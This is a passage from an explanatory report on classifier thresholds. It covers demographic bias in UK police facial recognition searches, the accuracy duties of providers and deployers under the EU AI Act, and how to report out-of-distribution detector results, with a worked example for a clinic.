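| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 increases the share of people in the database whom the program finds by 1.6 percentage points, but it also raises the rate of false candidates for Black women from 1.2% to 9.9%. The exact rates are uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, and the standard error of the 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so the program has many more chances to find a lookalike.

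In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), Wilding and Boffey reported from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, it had also significantly reduced the impact of the bias.

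The number of potential matches is a poor measure of success because it counts a false match the same as a correct one, so a threshold of zero would maximise it. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only eight points, far less than the fall the police saw. Many of the lost leads may have been false, which would support the higher threshold. Or blurred CCTV images may score much lower than good photographs of volunteers, in which case the police lost many correct matches too, and this would support their position. Counting leads cannot show which explanation is right.

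The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office's summary puts the rate of correct matches at the police's setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's test. False candidates were common for Black women at those thresholds in the test.

The National Physical Laboratory explains that a false match harms people in the custody database, whom the police may then treat as suspects, rather than the person in the CCTV image. People in the database have no say in the threshold and may never learn that a search returned their photograph. The laboratory also estimated who would be falsely matched if the searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the false top candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests it used.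 White men would be 29% of the false top candidates, although they account for 69% of the arrests.

The police's main defence is that a person checks every result. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, argued that returning to the original threshold best protected the public from people who could cause harm. This argument is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents.

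The checks have proved less reliable than the police suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a police inspectorate's report from November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some did too little to confirm a match before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the program and acted inappropriately.

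Outside oversight came late. According to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers were first warned in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, heard about the bias more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

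The law should not prescribe one threshold for all face-matching programs. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores from different programs are not comparable, and that a threshold may need adjusting to the quality of the images. It makes more sense for the law to limit the results, for example by requiring a false-candidate rate of at most 1% for every group. On the test images, a threshold of 0.85 would narrowly fail that requirement and 0.90 would meet it.

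But the results at 0.90 are also unequal, since the program found 99% of the Asian men in the database and 83% of the Black men. Whoever sets the limits has to weigh missed matches against false ones, just as the police did. An outside body has the advantage that it can hear from people in the database as well as from detectives, and it doesn't have to defend a monthly count of leads. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

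### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many of those used in policing, employment and education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

| | Provider | Deployer |
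|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieves a level appropriate to the intended purpose, and states the level and how it was measured in the instructions | Follows the instructions, and makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Risk | Manages risks throughout the system's life, and tests it against measures and thresholds defined beforehand | Appoints competent people to oversee the system. Public bodies and some others must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it |
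| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data after the sale, and reports serious incidents | Watches the system in use, keeps its logs, and suspends use and informs the provider if it presents a risk |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for all high-risk systems. The appropriate level depends on the intended purpose, but the provider defines that purpose and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A deployer therefore can't lower the standard by declaring that it needs less accuracy. If it substantially modifies the system, or changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, it takes on the provider's duties. Adjusting a threshold within a range that the provider had planned for and tested would probably not count as a substantial modification, but a larger change might.

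For systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule where it would be disproportionate. Britain is outside the EU, so the rule did not bind the British police.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as policing and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, buyers who want a declared accuracy level generally have to ask for one in the contract, unless another law requires one.

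Assessors also need a way to judge what "appropriate" means. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, note that a program for sorting job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. Their catalogue standardises the procedure rather than the criteria. An assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and criteria for the application, and examines the measures taken to meet them. Two assessors could still set different limits for the same product, but each would have to explain the choice.

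### An evaluation report for researchers and users

Much of the conflict between comparability and usefulness comes from how little most evaluations report. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) recommend fixing the threshold without using the final test outliers, then keeping it for every set of outliers. They tried this on two detectors for CIFAR-10 images, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP trains the network to preserve distances between inputs. They set the threshold once using only ordinary images, to allow 5% false alarms, and once using CIFAR-100 images as well, as practice outliers. Errors in the table are errors about an image's origin.

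| | Threshold from ordinary images: ODIN / SNGP | Threshold with practice outliers: ODIN / SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5.0 / 5.0% | 19.6 / 16.2% |
| Missed: TinyImageNet (objects) | 4.3 / 14.1% | 0.5 / 3.2% |
| Missed: LSUN (scenes) | 11.4 / 5.0% | 1.9 / 0.9% |
| Missed: SVHN (house numbers) | 50.9 / 5.0% | 17.0 / 0.8% |

ODIN has an AUROC of 89.9% on the house numbers, but at the first threshold it misses half of them. SNGP is the better choice for a user who expects house numbers, and ODIN is better for one who expects unfamiliar objects and can tolerate only 5% false alarms. A researcher can still compare the two detectors because the same rule applied to both.

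The table does not show how often the classifier would be wrong on the images it is allowed to answer. A report for the clinic would need that too, along with a requirement written before the test. Suppose the clinic decides that staff can review at most 100 of every 1,000 photographs, and that at most 5% of the remaining answers may be wrong. For the invented detectors A and B, with thresholds fixed beforehand, the main entries would be these:

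| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 95% interval for selective risk | 3.2% to 5.9% | 0.8% to 2.6% |
| Better choice if a miss is | Less than 6 times as bad as a false alarm | More than 6 times as bad |

B keeps wrong answers well below the limit, but it sends staff 300 photographs instead of 100. A stays within the review limit and its selective risk in the test is below 5%, but the interval extends to 5.9%. The clinic cannot yet be confident that either detector meets its requirement. If A's true risk is 4.4%, the clinic would probably need to test nearly 5,000 photographs to bring the top of the interval down to 5%.

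The same report should give AUROC for researchers. It should also give separate results for each kind of outlier and each group of patients, because an average can hide a problem with purple ink or a single value of 9.9% when the others are near zero. The net-benefit or cost curve should appear next to the table so that a clinic with other priorities can see whether its choice would differ.

The company could also publish an anonymous row for every test photograph, with its score, origin, correct label and the classifier's answer. Other clinics could then apply their own thresholds and losses, including a loss of 100 for a missed melanoma, without asking the company to rerun the test.
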